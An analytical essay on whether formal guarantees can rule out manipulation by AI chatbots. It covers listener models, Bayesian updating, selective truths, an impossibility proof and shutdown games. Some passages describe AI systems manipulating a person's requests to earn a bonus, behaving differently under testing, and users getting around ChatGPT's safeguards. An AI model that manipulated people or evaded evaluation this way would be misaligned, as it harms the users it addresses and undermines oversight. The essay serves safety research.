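# Guarantees against AI manipulation and the problem of the worst-case human

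## What a guarantee against manipulation has to state

Manipulation is influencing people by means other than giving them good reasons. A chatbot can manipulate people with falsehoods or with carefully selected truths. Developers test their systems for manipulation, but a test covers only the conversations that somebody thought to try. A *manipulation guarantee* would go further. It is a precise statement, meant to be proved or tested, that an AI system will not manipulate the people it addresses.

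A guarantee against manipulation has to assume something about the people it protects, because the same sentence can inform one listener and mislead another. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing that assumption. A guarantee that must hold for every conceivable human forbids nearly everything a system could do, including staying silent, while a guarantee that covers fewer people leaves someone unprotected.

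### One conversation about a loan

A woman asks a chatbot whether she should take out a loan to clear her credit card. The chatbot asks about her income, then tells her that most borrowers in her position repay without trouble. She then decides whether to take the loan.

The chatbot's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible reply, given the conversation so far. A guarantee has to cover the policy rather than a single reply, because the same system will talk to many other people and may answer them differently. It also has to cover whole conversations. If an engineer can show only that each turn is safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before, then the guaranteed probability that all fifty turns of a conversation are safe is only about 60%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from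 this decay and derives tighter bounds from how conversations stay within or move between certain regions of a model's internal representation.

The *human model* is a rule, possibly random, that gives a person's beliefs or actions after a given conversation. Her next message is one of those actions, so a policy and a human model together generate complete conversations and their results. Someone must then specify which results are bad. In this case, a bad result might be that she takes the loan when she would have been better off without it.

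Write $\pi$ for the policy, $h$ for a human model, $B$ for the set of bad outcomes and $\varepsilon$ for the probability of failure that the engineer will tolerate. The guarantee then reads:

$$\Pr_{\pi,h}[\text{outcome} \in B] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in H.$$

$H$ is the *listener class*, the set of human models for which the guarantee must hold. This is a *worst-case guarantee* because it must hold "for every" member of the class, however rare. A guarantee about the average would be much weaker. For example, a chatbot that treats ninety-nine customers well and reliably ruins the hundredth has an average failure rate of 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the chatbot meets the average guarantee but fails the worst-case one, because the hundredth customer's probability of ruin is 100%.

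### How a sentence moves a belief

A designer can make a human model as crude or as elaborate as they like, but the reference point for most models is a listener who follows Bayes' rule.

Suppose the woman starts out giving a 40% chance to the proposition that she can repay the loan without hardship. This is her *prior*, her degree of belief before the new evidence. The evidence is the chatbot's sentence about borrowers in her position. How far it should move her depends on how much likelier the chatbot is to write that sentence when the loan is affordable than when it isn't. Say she reckons that the chatbot writes it to 90% of the people who can afford their loans and to 30% of those who can't. The *likelihood ratio* is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

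$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Her prior odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 2 to 1, so her *posterior*, the belief she holds after the sentence, is about 67%.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine the 90% and the 30%. They are her opinion of the chatbot, and so part of the human model. A *credulous listener*, who takes what she is told at or near face value, might suppose that the chatbot writes this sentence to only 3% of people who can't afford the loan. The ratio is then 30, and her belief rises to 95%. A suspicious listener might think that lenders' chatbots mostly say this to people they are about to cheat. If her ratio is one third, her belief drops to 18%. All three women apply the rule correctly. If the chatbot in fact sends the sentence to everybody, the correct ratio is 1, and a listener who knew that would stay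 at 40%.

### Which outcomes are bad

An utterance can count as manipulative because of its effect on the listener (an *effect-based criterion*) or because of the speaker's aim (an *intent-based criterion*). Everyday talk mixes the two, and so does much of the philosophy of deception among humans, in which deception traditionally requires an intention to deceive.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues for defining AI deception and manipulation without reference to mental states. Whether current AI systems have beliefs or intentions is highly controversial, and even if they do, it is hard to establish which ones. The mental states of the humans behind the system can't be used instead, because a language model can invent a slander about a real person that no human intended, and a political campaign may send out thousands of generated messages without anyone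 on its staff knowing that some of them mislead. Tarsney's strongest reason is that a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever its mental states. He concedes that intent could matter as evidence, since a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances.

He defines a statement, of any length, as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to push the listener's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to push her beliefs further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when someone has presented her with all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and she has had enough time to deliberate given the difficulty of the question.

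Tarsney calls the conditions "semi-ideal" because he does not assume that the person draws the right conclusions from the records put before her, or that she deliberates rationally. He wants an experimenter to be able to put people in these conditions, or close to them, and observe what they think. A more idealised standard would need a judge to decide what is rational or good for her, and he fears that AI systems would then deceive people for those people's own good, for example by concealing evidence of a vaccine's side effects to keep them confident that vaccines are generally safe. When the person decides from the semi-ideal vantage point whether to "endorse" something, she considers what is appropriate in her actual circumstances. For example, a fully informed borrower has no need to ask for a second quote, but she may well advise her uninformed self to get one.

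The definition can be applied numerically to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the woman starts out believing she has a 40% chance of repaying comfortably, and under semi-ideal conditions she would put it at 55%. The chatbot's sentence is deceptive if it lowers her estimate or raises it above 70%, because either change leaves her further from 55% than she was before.

| Listener | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards | Distance from 55% | Deceptive for her? |
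|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately trusting | 3 | 67% | 12 points | No |
| Credulous | 30 | 95% | 40 points | Yes |
| Suspicious | 1/3 | 18% | 37 points | Yes |

So the same true, bland sentence passes or fails depending on who reads it. For choices, Tarsney uses a ranking instead of a distance. If the woman would have declined the loan on her own, a sentence that tends to make her take it is manipulative when she would judge, from the semi-ideal vantage point, that taking it is worse than declining.

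The phrase "tends to" is too weak for a worst-case guarantee, which has to cover even the most suggestible person. Tarsney proposes to assess a system by comparing many people's beliefs and choices on many questions at baseline, after exposure to its output, and under the best approximation to semi-ideal conditions that evaluators can manage. That would show how the system affects people on the whole, but not how it affects the most suggestible of them. Tarsney also thinks direct measurement is hopeless at scale, because one model would take thousands of hours of human work and developers can produce fine-tuned variants cheaply.

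Other definitions keep more of the ordinary concept of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions and arranges their elements along four axes. The first is *incentives*, meaning whether influencing people raises the reward the system receives in training. A loan chatbot rewarded for completed applications has such an incentive. A system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. *Harm*, on one account the paper cites, means that she would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

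Each axis has problems. An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because training may never teach the system to exploit it, and it isn't strictly necessary, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by luck. There is no agreed way to measure intent (the existing formal definitions have their own problems), but a definition that leaves it out also includes systems that did something harmful once by accident while exploring. Judgements of harm depend on values, and become politically contentious when the influence concerns opinions. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Tarsney disagrees, pointing out that advertisements work on people who know what advertisements are. For the purposes of a guarantee he seems to be right, since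 a borrower who knows that the chatbot earns a commission can still end up with a loan she regrets.

Manipulation can also be defined by the method of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts an output as manipulative when it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This separates a bad process from a bad result. For example, someone persuaded by sound reasons to give a child a nutritious meal has not been manipulated, even if the meal harms the child because of an allergy nobody knew about. But a sentence can exploit a bias only in a listener who has it, so this definition needs a human model too.

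### Why engineers want "every"

The demand for worst-case guarantees comes from safety engineering. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued for applying it to AI because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. Adversaries search for inputs that testers overlooked, conditions change after deployment, and a system might detect that it is being tested and behave accordingly. They drew a comparison with bridge engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

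They proposed that a developer supply three things. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a sound upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. In the loan case, the human models in $H$ are the relevant part of the world model, the set $B$ defines the specification, and the verifier has to establish the inequality.

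Without a world model, one can verify only properties of the text itself. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that computes firm bounds on the risk in a language model's output for a given prompt, and extends them to statistical claims about a whole distribution by sampling prompts. For each of five models, it established with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky. This is a substantial result, but the verifier does not model the listener. A verifier of this kind could check that a chatbot rarely writes "approval guaranteed", but whether the woman ends up with a loan she would reject on informed reflection also depends on her.

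Dalrymple and colleagues saw this difficulty in their example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They note that specifying harm directly, as the effect-based criterion does, takes a very detailed world model, because the result of advice depends on many kinds of facts about the world. One could instead use the intent-based criterion and forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system.

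They also doubted that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggested replacing the single prediction with a set. The world model would list a class of possible behaviours for each human, and the verifier would check the specification against every behaviour in that class. They wanted world models to over-approximate where feasible, including too many possibilities rather than too few. The top level of their scale of world models uses no model and requires safety in all possible worlds. They added that nobody will be able to apply that much rigour to social phenomena.

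The programme based on these ideas has since shifted its focus away from human listeners. Dalrymple launched it at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, to build support for letting powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had stopped its machine-learning phase because AI companies' models were advancing faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the phase was meant to develop would arrive anyway. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved that phase's £18 million into tools for mathematical proof, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and put cybersecurity first. Her long list of possible applications, from cryptographic libraries to vaccine supply chains, includes nothing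 on persuasion. The £59 million programme now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, presented methods for certifying chatbots against "catastrophic conversational risks". A security proof comes with a threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do, and the proof covers every attacker within those limits. Persuasion lacks such a model. A guarantee against manipulation would need one that states how a listener can and cannot interpret a sentence.

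### Standards that sort nothing

A guarantee can include every required part and still be *vacuous*, meaning it fails to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, for example by permitting all of them. Suppose $H$ contains only people who ignore chatbots, so that every sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change what they do. Then no policy can lead them into a bad loan, and a swindler's chatbot passes along with an honest one. An intent-based criterion also permits every policy if one assumes that AI systems have no intentions.

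A guarantee may also define manipulation so broadly that it forbids almost every AI system. Carroll and colleagues discuss proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it is harmful, and object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them. For example, software that chooses the order of a pupil's mathematics exercises is useful only because it changes what the pupil believes.

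The choice of listener class $H$ can make a guarantee stricter or looser. With $B$ and $\varepsilon$ fixed, adding a human model to $H$ can remove policies from the permitted set but can never restore one. An engineer can allow for a few more kinds of storm by adding some steel to a bridge, but one who keeps adding human models to $H$ out of the same caution may rule out every policy, even one that never replies.

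## Why a guarantee for every possible human forbids almost everything

If an engineer assumes nothing about people and lets the listener class $H$ contain every human model that anyone could define, no policy can meet the guarantee. The proof works even for a sentence as harmless as one giving a train time.

### The argument

A man asks a chatbot when the next train to Leeds leaves, and it truthfully answers "9:14". As before, the bad outcome is that the person takes a loan he would be better off without. The argument has five premises.

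1. The guarantee must hold for every human model in $H$.
2. Every function from conversations to reactions belongs to $H$.
3. Whether the system has breached the guarantee depends only on how the person reacts, and at least one reaction (here, taking the loan) is bad.
4. At each turn the system has at least two options, one of which is silence, and a human model may react differently to each.
5. The tolerated probability of failure, $\varepsilon$, is below one half.

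It follows that no policy meets the guarantee.

Suppose a chatbot always answers "9:14". We can define a function that returns "takes the loan" if the reply is "9:14" and "catches the train" otherwise. This function is a *constructed listener*, a human model defined so that one chosen utterance harms it. It is in $H$ by premise 2, its reaction is a breach by premise 3, and one such breach is enough to violate the guarantee by premise 1. The same construction works against "I don't know", a stern warning about debt, and even silence, since some function returns "takes the loan" when the chatbot doesn't answer.

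Such a man probably doesn't exist, but the proof doesn't depend on his existence, because Premise 2 allows any rule that assigns reactions to conversations, even if no human psychology could produce it.

An even quicker proof uses the function in $H$ that returns "takes the loan" after every conversation, because no policy can change the outcome for this listener. But the engineer can fairly reply that the chatbot didn't cause that loan, and can exclude anyone whom no reply would have saved. The guarantee is still impossible when every listener has at least one safe reply, as we assume from here on.

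### Replying at random

A chatbot can largely avoid the "9:14" listener by varying its answers. If it chooses evenly among ten replies, it hits the fatal one only 10% of the time, and with a thousand replies only 0.1% of the time. To defeat a policy that randomises, one needs listeners who react badly to every reply *except* one. With four possible replies, they look like this:

| Listener | "9:14" | "Check the departure board" | "Which station?" | Silence |
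|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Loan | Loan | Loan |
| B | Loan | Safe | Loan | Loan |
| C | Loan | Loan | Safe | Loan |
| D | Loan | Loan | Loan | Safe |

In general, let there be $n$ possible replies, let the policy give them probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and let listener $i$ be safe only after reply $i$. Listener $i$ then takes the loan with probability $1 - p_i$. The probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is no larger than $1/n$, and therefore

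$$\max_i\,(1 - p_i) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Under any policy, some listener in the table takes the loan with probability at least 75%. This lower bound rises to 90% with ten replies and 99.9% with a thousand. Even with only two options, one sentence and silence, it is 50%, which is why premise 5 requires only that $\varepsilon$ be below one half. The same $n$ listeners defeat every policy, so choosing them doesn't require knowing the policy in advance.

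An engineer might give up on a fixed threshold and instead make the worst case as good as possible. A policy that gives every reply the same probability fails each listener with probability exactly $1 - 1/n$, and the bound shows that no policy has a better worst case. The safest chatbot by this measure would therefore pick its replies at random from everything it could type, including gibberish.

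Asking only that the policy be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well for every listener and better for some, doesn't help either. Of any two different policies, each gives some reply a higher probability than the other does, so each serves some listener better. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including a swindler's. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the same is true for learning agents in general if the class of environments includes all the computable ones. The proof constructs "buddy environments" that reward a given policy and punish its rivals. So with an unrestricted class, neither test can distinguish between policies, because the fixed threshold forbids all of them and Pareto optimality permits all of them.

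### Adapting to the person

A good adviser doesn't treat everybody alike, and a chatbot could ask questions until it knows whom it is talking to. Each listener in the table does have a safe reply, after all. But two statements that sound similar come apart here:

$$\forall h\ \exists \pi:\ \pi \text{ is safe for } h \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists \pi\ \forall h:\ \pi \text{ is safe for } h.$$

The left-hand statement allows a different policy for each listener, and it is true for listeners A to D. The guarantee needs the right-hand statement, which requires a single policy that is safe for all four, and that statement is false. A policy that adapts to its listener would be safe for all four only if the conversation always revealed which listener it had before any harm occurred.

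A chatbot's policy can depend only on what has happened so far. Imagine two people who have typed the same messages at the same speed and differ only in how they will react to the next turn. Ann will take the loan if the chatbot stays silent, and Ben will take it if the chatbot replies. The history is the same in both cases, so the chatbot replies to both with the same probability, and at least one of them takes the loan with probability 50% or more. Under Premise 2, such a pair exists after every history, however long. Asking another question doesn't help, because a question is also a reply, and Ben takes the loan when he reads it.

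Hutter (2000) used a similar pair of environments in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* to show the limits of an ideal agent meant to cope with any computable environment. The agent's first output sends it either to "heaven", where it receives full reward forever, or to "hell", where it receives none. The output that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. An agent that knew its environment would always reach heaven, but no single agent does well in both.

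Hutter also considered environments in which only one of many outputs earns a reward. An agent can try the outputs one by one, and with $n$ of them it finds the right one after at most $n - 1$ failures. That works when failures do little harm, but a chatbot gets no second attempt if a borrower signs a ruinous contract after its first wrong reply. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) distinguishes actions that set an agent back temporarily from irreversible ones, which it calls "traps". For environments where an agent can't recover from early mistakes, the paper identifies policies that are optimal only in a worst-case sense.

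Adaptation can fail even with unlimited time. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that for any computable policy, there is a computable environment where it never learns to do well, even on average over time. The policy's shortfall tends to the largest possible value. The environment in this proof depends on the policy, as the "9:14" listener does.

A guarantee faces a further obstacle when the bad outcomes depend on what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person by a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function fits her behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that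 produces that behaviour whatever she wants.

So a woman who accepts the loan may want it and choose well, or she may want to stay out of debt and reliably choose what is worst for her. A chatbot that predicts her perfectly still can't tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how badly the system can do as a result. Whatever it does, some reward function makes its *regret*, its shortfall from the best it could have done, at least half the largest regret possible. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation with the opposite reward function is about as simple as the sensible one. They conclude that the system needs assumptions about people that it can't get by observing them.

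More recent work on people who are still learning supports a similar conclusion. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, roughly someone whose average shortfall from the best choices shrinks toward zero over time. An observer can work out this learner's favourite action in each situation, but generally nothing else about her preferences. General guarantees become possible when the observer assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, a model in which people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. The paper acknowledges that this model doesn't capture the bounded rationality of real people.

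### The shutdown games

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) study AI systems that a person may want to switch off. They give an example of a system that goes wrong because it relies on a single model of the human. The system uses *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which it tries to serve preferences that it infers from the person's behaviour.

The person wants option 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and option 0 is shutdown. The system first decides whether to manipulate the person, then receives a request, then picks an option. The person asks for the option he wants unless the system manipulates him. In one of the two human models, manipulation moves his request one place along the circle 0, 1, 2, 0. In the other, as the paper's diagram defines it, manipulation moves the request two places.

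Manipulation earns a bonus, and a system that knows the human model can undo the shift and deliver what the person really wanted. CIRL therefore manipulates, and decodes the request according to whichever model it thinks more probable. If it is right, the expected payoff is above 2/3. If it is wrong, the paper puts the payoff at −2/3, which is worse than the 0 that the person gets from shutdown. (The payoff formula printed with the example gives 0 for a wrong guess. The −2/3 follows if the bonus for manipulating is negligible.)

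Decoding that is right for one model is wrong for the other, so neither of CIRL's policies does well under both. But a simpler policy, leaving the person alone and doing as he asks, scores 2/3 in both games. The pair is therefore a weaker counterexample than Hutter's heaven and hell, where no policy does well in both.

The plain policy passes because the two human models agree about how people behave when left alone. Premise 2 also allows for a person whose request moves one place along when the system *doesn't* manipulate him, so that agreement no longer holds. Under the same payoff formula, leaving this person alone and obeying him scores −2/3.

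Carey and Everitt's general theorem depends on a restriction of this kind. They call a person *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever she should expect to do worse by letting the system continue. They prove that a system obeys shutdown requests and keeps the person vigilant exactly when it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in her values and behaviour that preserves her vigilance. One half of the proof takes a system that might disobey and defines a person who asks for shutdown and for whom disobedience is as harmful as the proof requires. The other half, which derives the guarantee from obedience and vigilance, holds only because the theorem leaves out people who stop being vigilant. Carey and Everitt say that a system has the property only "relative to a particular human and interaction".

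### What credulity alone condemns

The guarantee is impossible because it must cover people who draw conclusions that a message gives no grounds for. Gullibility isn't the cause. The man who takes a loan after reading "9:14" doesn't believe too much of what the chatbot tells him, but nothing in that message supports taking a loan.

Imagine a listener might believe exactly what the chatbot states, with complete confidence, and infer nothing further. A true statement that contains everything relevant to his question can't mislead him, and silence leaves his beliefs unchanged. A guarantee against deceiving listeners like him is demanding, but a chatbot can meet it by telling the whole truth or saying nothing. The guarantee becomes impossible only if it must also cover listeners who draw arbitrary inferences.

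Credulity alone still condemns a good deal of ordinary speech:

- **Errors.** If the chatbot's timetable is wrong 2% of the time, it misleads the credulous traveller 2% of the time, which is too often if $\varepsilon$ is 1%. A traveller who also checks the departure board comes to no harm.
- **Fiction.** Someone who believes every sentence will believe a bedtime story. Loose everyday phrases cause similar trouble, and American consumer law has already had to consider the customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.
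- **Hedged claims.** "The train will probably be on time" misleads a listener who drops the "probably". Even one who keeps it may end up further from the truth. Suppose he starts at 50%, hears an accurate forecast of 80%, and adopts it. On one such day in five the train is late, and the forecast has moved him the wrong way. This counts against the forecast only if the standard compares beliefs with the facts and not with what the evidence supports.
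- **Selective truths.** A credulous listener may reason well from the facts in front of her but never ask why the chatbot chose to show her those facts.

Showing someone only part of the evidence can do as much damage as lying. Suppose a lender has ten customer reviews, three good and seven bad, and a borrower starts with even odds that it treats customers fairly. She considers each good review twice as likely if the lender is fair as if it is unfair, and each bad review half as likely. All ten reviews together multiply her odds by $2^3 \times (1/2)^7 = 1/16$, which leaves her about 6% confident that the lender is fair. If a chatbot shows her only the three good reviews, her odds become 8 to 1 and her confidence rises to 89%, even though all three reviews are genuine.

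Some true statements mislead ordinary listeners but not literal-minded ones. Tarsney gives the example of a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that will raise taxes for everyone. Most voters assume that a politician who meant everyone would have said so, but a strict literalist doesn't, since "some" is compatible with "all". A listener class made up only of literal believers would therefore miss some of the deceptions that work best on normal people.

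These demands would severely restrict a chatbot, but they do distinguish good policies from bad ones, because an accurate timetable meets them and an outdated one doesn't.

### Whether Tarsney's standard escapes

Tarsney judges a statement by whether it moves the listener away from what she would endorse on informed reflection. This seems to help, because each listener supplies her own standard. For choices, he compares what she does with what she would have done if the speaker hadn't intervened. A chatbot that never writes anything changes no one's choices, so its permanent silence can't count as manipulation, and premise 4 fails.

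Every actual message can still be manipulative for somebody. Under this standard, a human model must specify what the person would do if left alone, what they would endorse on informed reflection, and how they react to each message. If the class of human models is unrestricted, it includes every combination of the three. One such model is a woman who would decline a loan if left alone and would endorse declining it, but who takes it after reading any message, even one that only gives a train time. Tarsney does not assume that people deliberate well even in his semi-ideal conditions, so her irrationality doesn't disqualify her.

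A policy that sends her a message with probability $s$ fails her with probability $s$, so the guarantee requires $s \le \varepsilon$. The standard no longer forbids everything, but with $\varepsilon$ at 1% the chatbot may answer at most one request in a hundred.

Silence in the middle of a conversation is not safe in the same way. A statement can be any length, so an evaluator can treat a whole transcript as a single statement. A chatbot that answers nine questions about a lender and ignores the tenth may well mislead the person asking.

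Tarsney asks only how a statement *tends* to affect real people, which gives constructed listeners no weight. Used this way, his standard avoids the argument, but letting each listener supply her own standard isn't enough to avoid it.

### Why the worst case is manageable in cryptography

Engineers in other fields also demand guarantees against every behaviour of an environment they don't control, and they sometimes run into the same problem. In *synthesis*, a computer tries to construct a device that meets its specification whatever inputs arrive. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, give an example simplified from their own hardware work. A device receives requests and cancellations and issues grants. It must eventually grant every request, but must not issue a grant in the step after a cancellation or another grant. If the environment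 sends a cancellation at every step, the device can never grant anything. The specification is therefore "unrealizable", meaning that no device satisfies it.

Their remedy is to add an assumption about the environment and keep it as weak as possible. Assuming that cancellations never arrive makes the specification realizable, but a device built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines an environment assumption as any non-empty set of environment strategies, and $H$ is the same kind of set for human listeners. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that the finished system guarantees nothing when the environment violates the assumption. Likewise, a guarantee that assumes $H$ does not cover a human outside it.

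Cryptography is the encouraging case because its guarantees hold against hostile opponents. When cryptographers promise security against every adversary, they usually mean every adversary with limited computing power, which excludes an attacker who tries all possible keys. The guarantee works because breaking a good cipher is so hard that an attacker within the limit has only a tiny chance of success.

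Limiting a listener's computing power would achieve nothing, because a constructed listener only has to react, without solving the kind of difficult problem an attacker must solve to do damage. For example, the rule "take the loan unless the reply is 9:14" is one line of code that any phone could run.

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem with constructed adversaries. A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, and people rely on nobody being able to find a "collision", two texts with the same result. There are more texts than results, so collisions must exist. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, explains that for any fixed hash function, there is a short, fast program that finds a collision because the collision is already written into it. The statement "no efficient program finds a collision" is therefore false, even if no human knows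 how to write that program.

Theorists traditionally solve this problem by fixing the adversary first and then using a random key to pick the hash function from a large family. A program with one collision written into it then works only for the keys under which those two texts happen to collide. A chatbot that randomises its replies relies on the same method, and the bound of $1 - 1/n$ shows why it fails. Randomising works against an adversary who succeeds for very few keys, but the constructed listener takes the loan after every reply except one.

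Rogaway prefers another repair, because the designers of real hash functions such as SHA-1 never announced a random choice from a family. He states each theorem as an explicit recipe that turns an attack on a protocol into a collision, so if nobody can find a collision, nobody can break the protocol. This shifts attention from the programs that exist mathematically to those that people can actually produce. The nearest equivalent for manipulation would be to count only listeners whom somebody could actually find.

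A cryptographic device can also fail safely by sending nothing, since that reveals no secrets, but under premises 2 and 4 a chatbot has no safe way to fail. (Privacy is also harder to guarantee when publishing useful statistics about people, as Cynthia Dwork's impossibility result for databases shows.)

### The premise that each reply denies

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants a usable guarantee has to reject a premise.

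| Reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Admit only human models that describe plausible people | 2 |
| Admit only listeners who respond roughly as a rational person would | 2 |
| Protect nearly every human instead of every one | 1 |
| Compare the system's influence with that of a baseline speaker | 3 |
| Judge what the system aims at instead of what it causes | 3 |
| Treat permanent silence as harmless by definition | 4 |

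Evaluators who work with human participants already don't rely on premise 1. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for arguing that a system is safe to deploy, suggests thresholds such as 99% confidence that manipulation attempts succeed less than 0.1% of the time on each test task. It recommends a wide range of realistic human targets, a far smaller set than every function from conversations to reactions.

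Probably nobody will reject premise 5, since a guarantee that allows failure half the time is hardly worth having. Premise 2 is the easiest to give up, because no one thinks that every function describes a possible person. But an engineer who drops it has to say which functions describe possible people, and has to defend that choice to the people it leaves out.

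## Restricting the class of human models, and justifying the restriction

A guarantee permits a reply only if the reply is safe for every listener in the class $H$. Write $S(h)$ for the set of replies that are safe for listener $h$. The permitted set is the overlap of all these sets:

$$P(H) = \bigcap_{h \in H} S(h).$$

The overlap can only shrink as $H$ grows, so much depends on where an engineer stops adding listeners.

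### Three replies and four listeners

Suppose the woman who asked about a loan would be better off without it, and the chatbot has three possible replies: "most borrowers like you repay without trouble", "one in ten borrowers like you falls behind", or "talk to a debt adviser first". An engineer starts with one model of the listener and adds three more.

| Listener added | Reply that makes her take the loan | Replies still permitted |
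|---|---|---|
| Moderately trusting | None | All three |
| Credulous | "Most borrowers", which she reads as a promise | "One in ten", "Debt adviser" |
| Anxious | "One in ten", which makes her want a cushion of cash | "Debt adviser" |
| Constructed | "Debt adviser" | None |

A chatbot that chose evenly among the three at random would still fail each of the last three listeners a third of the time.

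If the engineer includes only the first listener in the class, she can prove that the reply "most borrowers" is safe. The proof is correct for moderately trusting people, but some borrowers are credulous, so the chatbot will still manipulate some of the people it addresses. If she includes every listener up to the fourth, she can't permit any reply. She will notice that mistake while designing the system, because no policy passes. But the proof won't reveal that a class is too small, and she may learn of it only when somebody comes to harm.

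Few people would object to leaving out the constructed listener. The anxious borrower is a harder case because the engineer may not know whether anyone reacts that way. Researchers in several fields have developed procedures for deciding which cases to leave out.

### Keeping every model that fits the data

A psychologist would probably start with experiments. She writes down a family of human models, records how people react to some sentences, and discards each model that makes those reactions very improbable. The remaining models form $H$.

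Suppose a hundred volunteers read "most borrowers like you repay without trouble" and twenty of them choose the loan. If every borrower has the same chance of choosing it, a standard 95% test rules out every model except those in which that chance is between about 13% and 29%, so the engineer has to plan for 29%. More volunteers would narrow the range.

But the volunteers may differ in how susceptible they are. Twenty people who always fall for the sentence and eighty who never do would produce the same result as a hundred people who each fall for it a fifth of the time. The difference matters greatly for a worst-case guarantee, but we can't detect it by having each person read the sentence once. Having the same person read it again doesn't solve the problem either, since the first reading may have changed her.

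Untested sentences cause a worse problem. A model may match real people on every sentence in the experiment and still predict that everyone will go to the lender after hearing "talk to a debt adviser first", if nobody tested that reply. Since the data can't rule out this model, the psychologist has to do so when she writes down the family, for instance by assuming that people react similarly to similar sentences. Much of the restriction then comes from that assumption, which has to hold for sentences she never tried.

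She can at least make the test stricter. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on psychological experiments. They asked it to predict each choice from a person's earlier ones, then also let it run alone, feeding its own choices back to it. A model that only copies recent behaviour can drift away from human behaviour under this second test. In a game of repeated choices between two uncertain rewards, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, a difference that passed an equivalence test with a margin of three points. In another task, it reproduced the mixture of learning strategies found across the population, which matters more for a guarantee than matching the average person.

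### Computing the weakest assumption

One can also start from the specification and look for the weakest assumptions about people that would allow some policy to meet it. Chatterjee and colleagues automated this kind of search for hardware, treating the device and its environment as two players moving around a graph. Their algorithm first forbids any environment move after which the specification could not be met even if both players cooperated. It then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to make certain moves repeatedly if it keeps getting the chance. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is computationally hard, so they accept a set from which no condition can be removed without making the specification unachievable again.

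Applying the first step literally to the loan would make the guarantee circular. The bad outcome has already happened once the borrower signs, so the algorithm would forbid signing. The guarantee would then cover only borrowers who are assumed never to take a bad loan.

The engineer could instead remove whole listeners and look for the largest class that leaves a permitted reply. In the table, removing any one of the credulous, anxious and constructed listeners is enough, so there are three largest classes, and nothing in the procedure favors the one without the constructed listener. Chatterjee and colleagues found the same kind of tie in hardware. In one example, a device can meet its specification if signal 1 is guaranteed to arrive eventually, or if signal 2 is. A guarantee that one of them will arrive, without specifying which, isn't enough, so no single weakest assumption exists.

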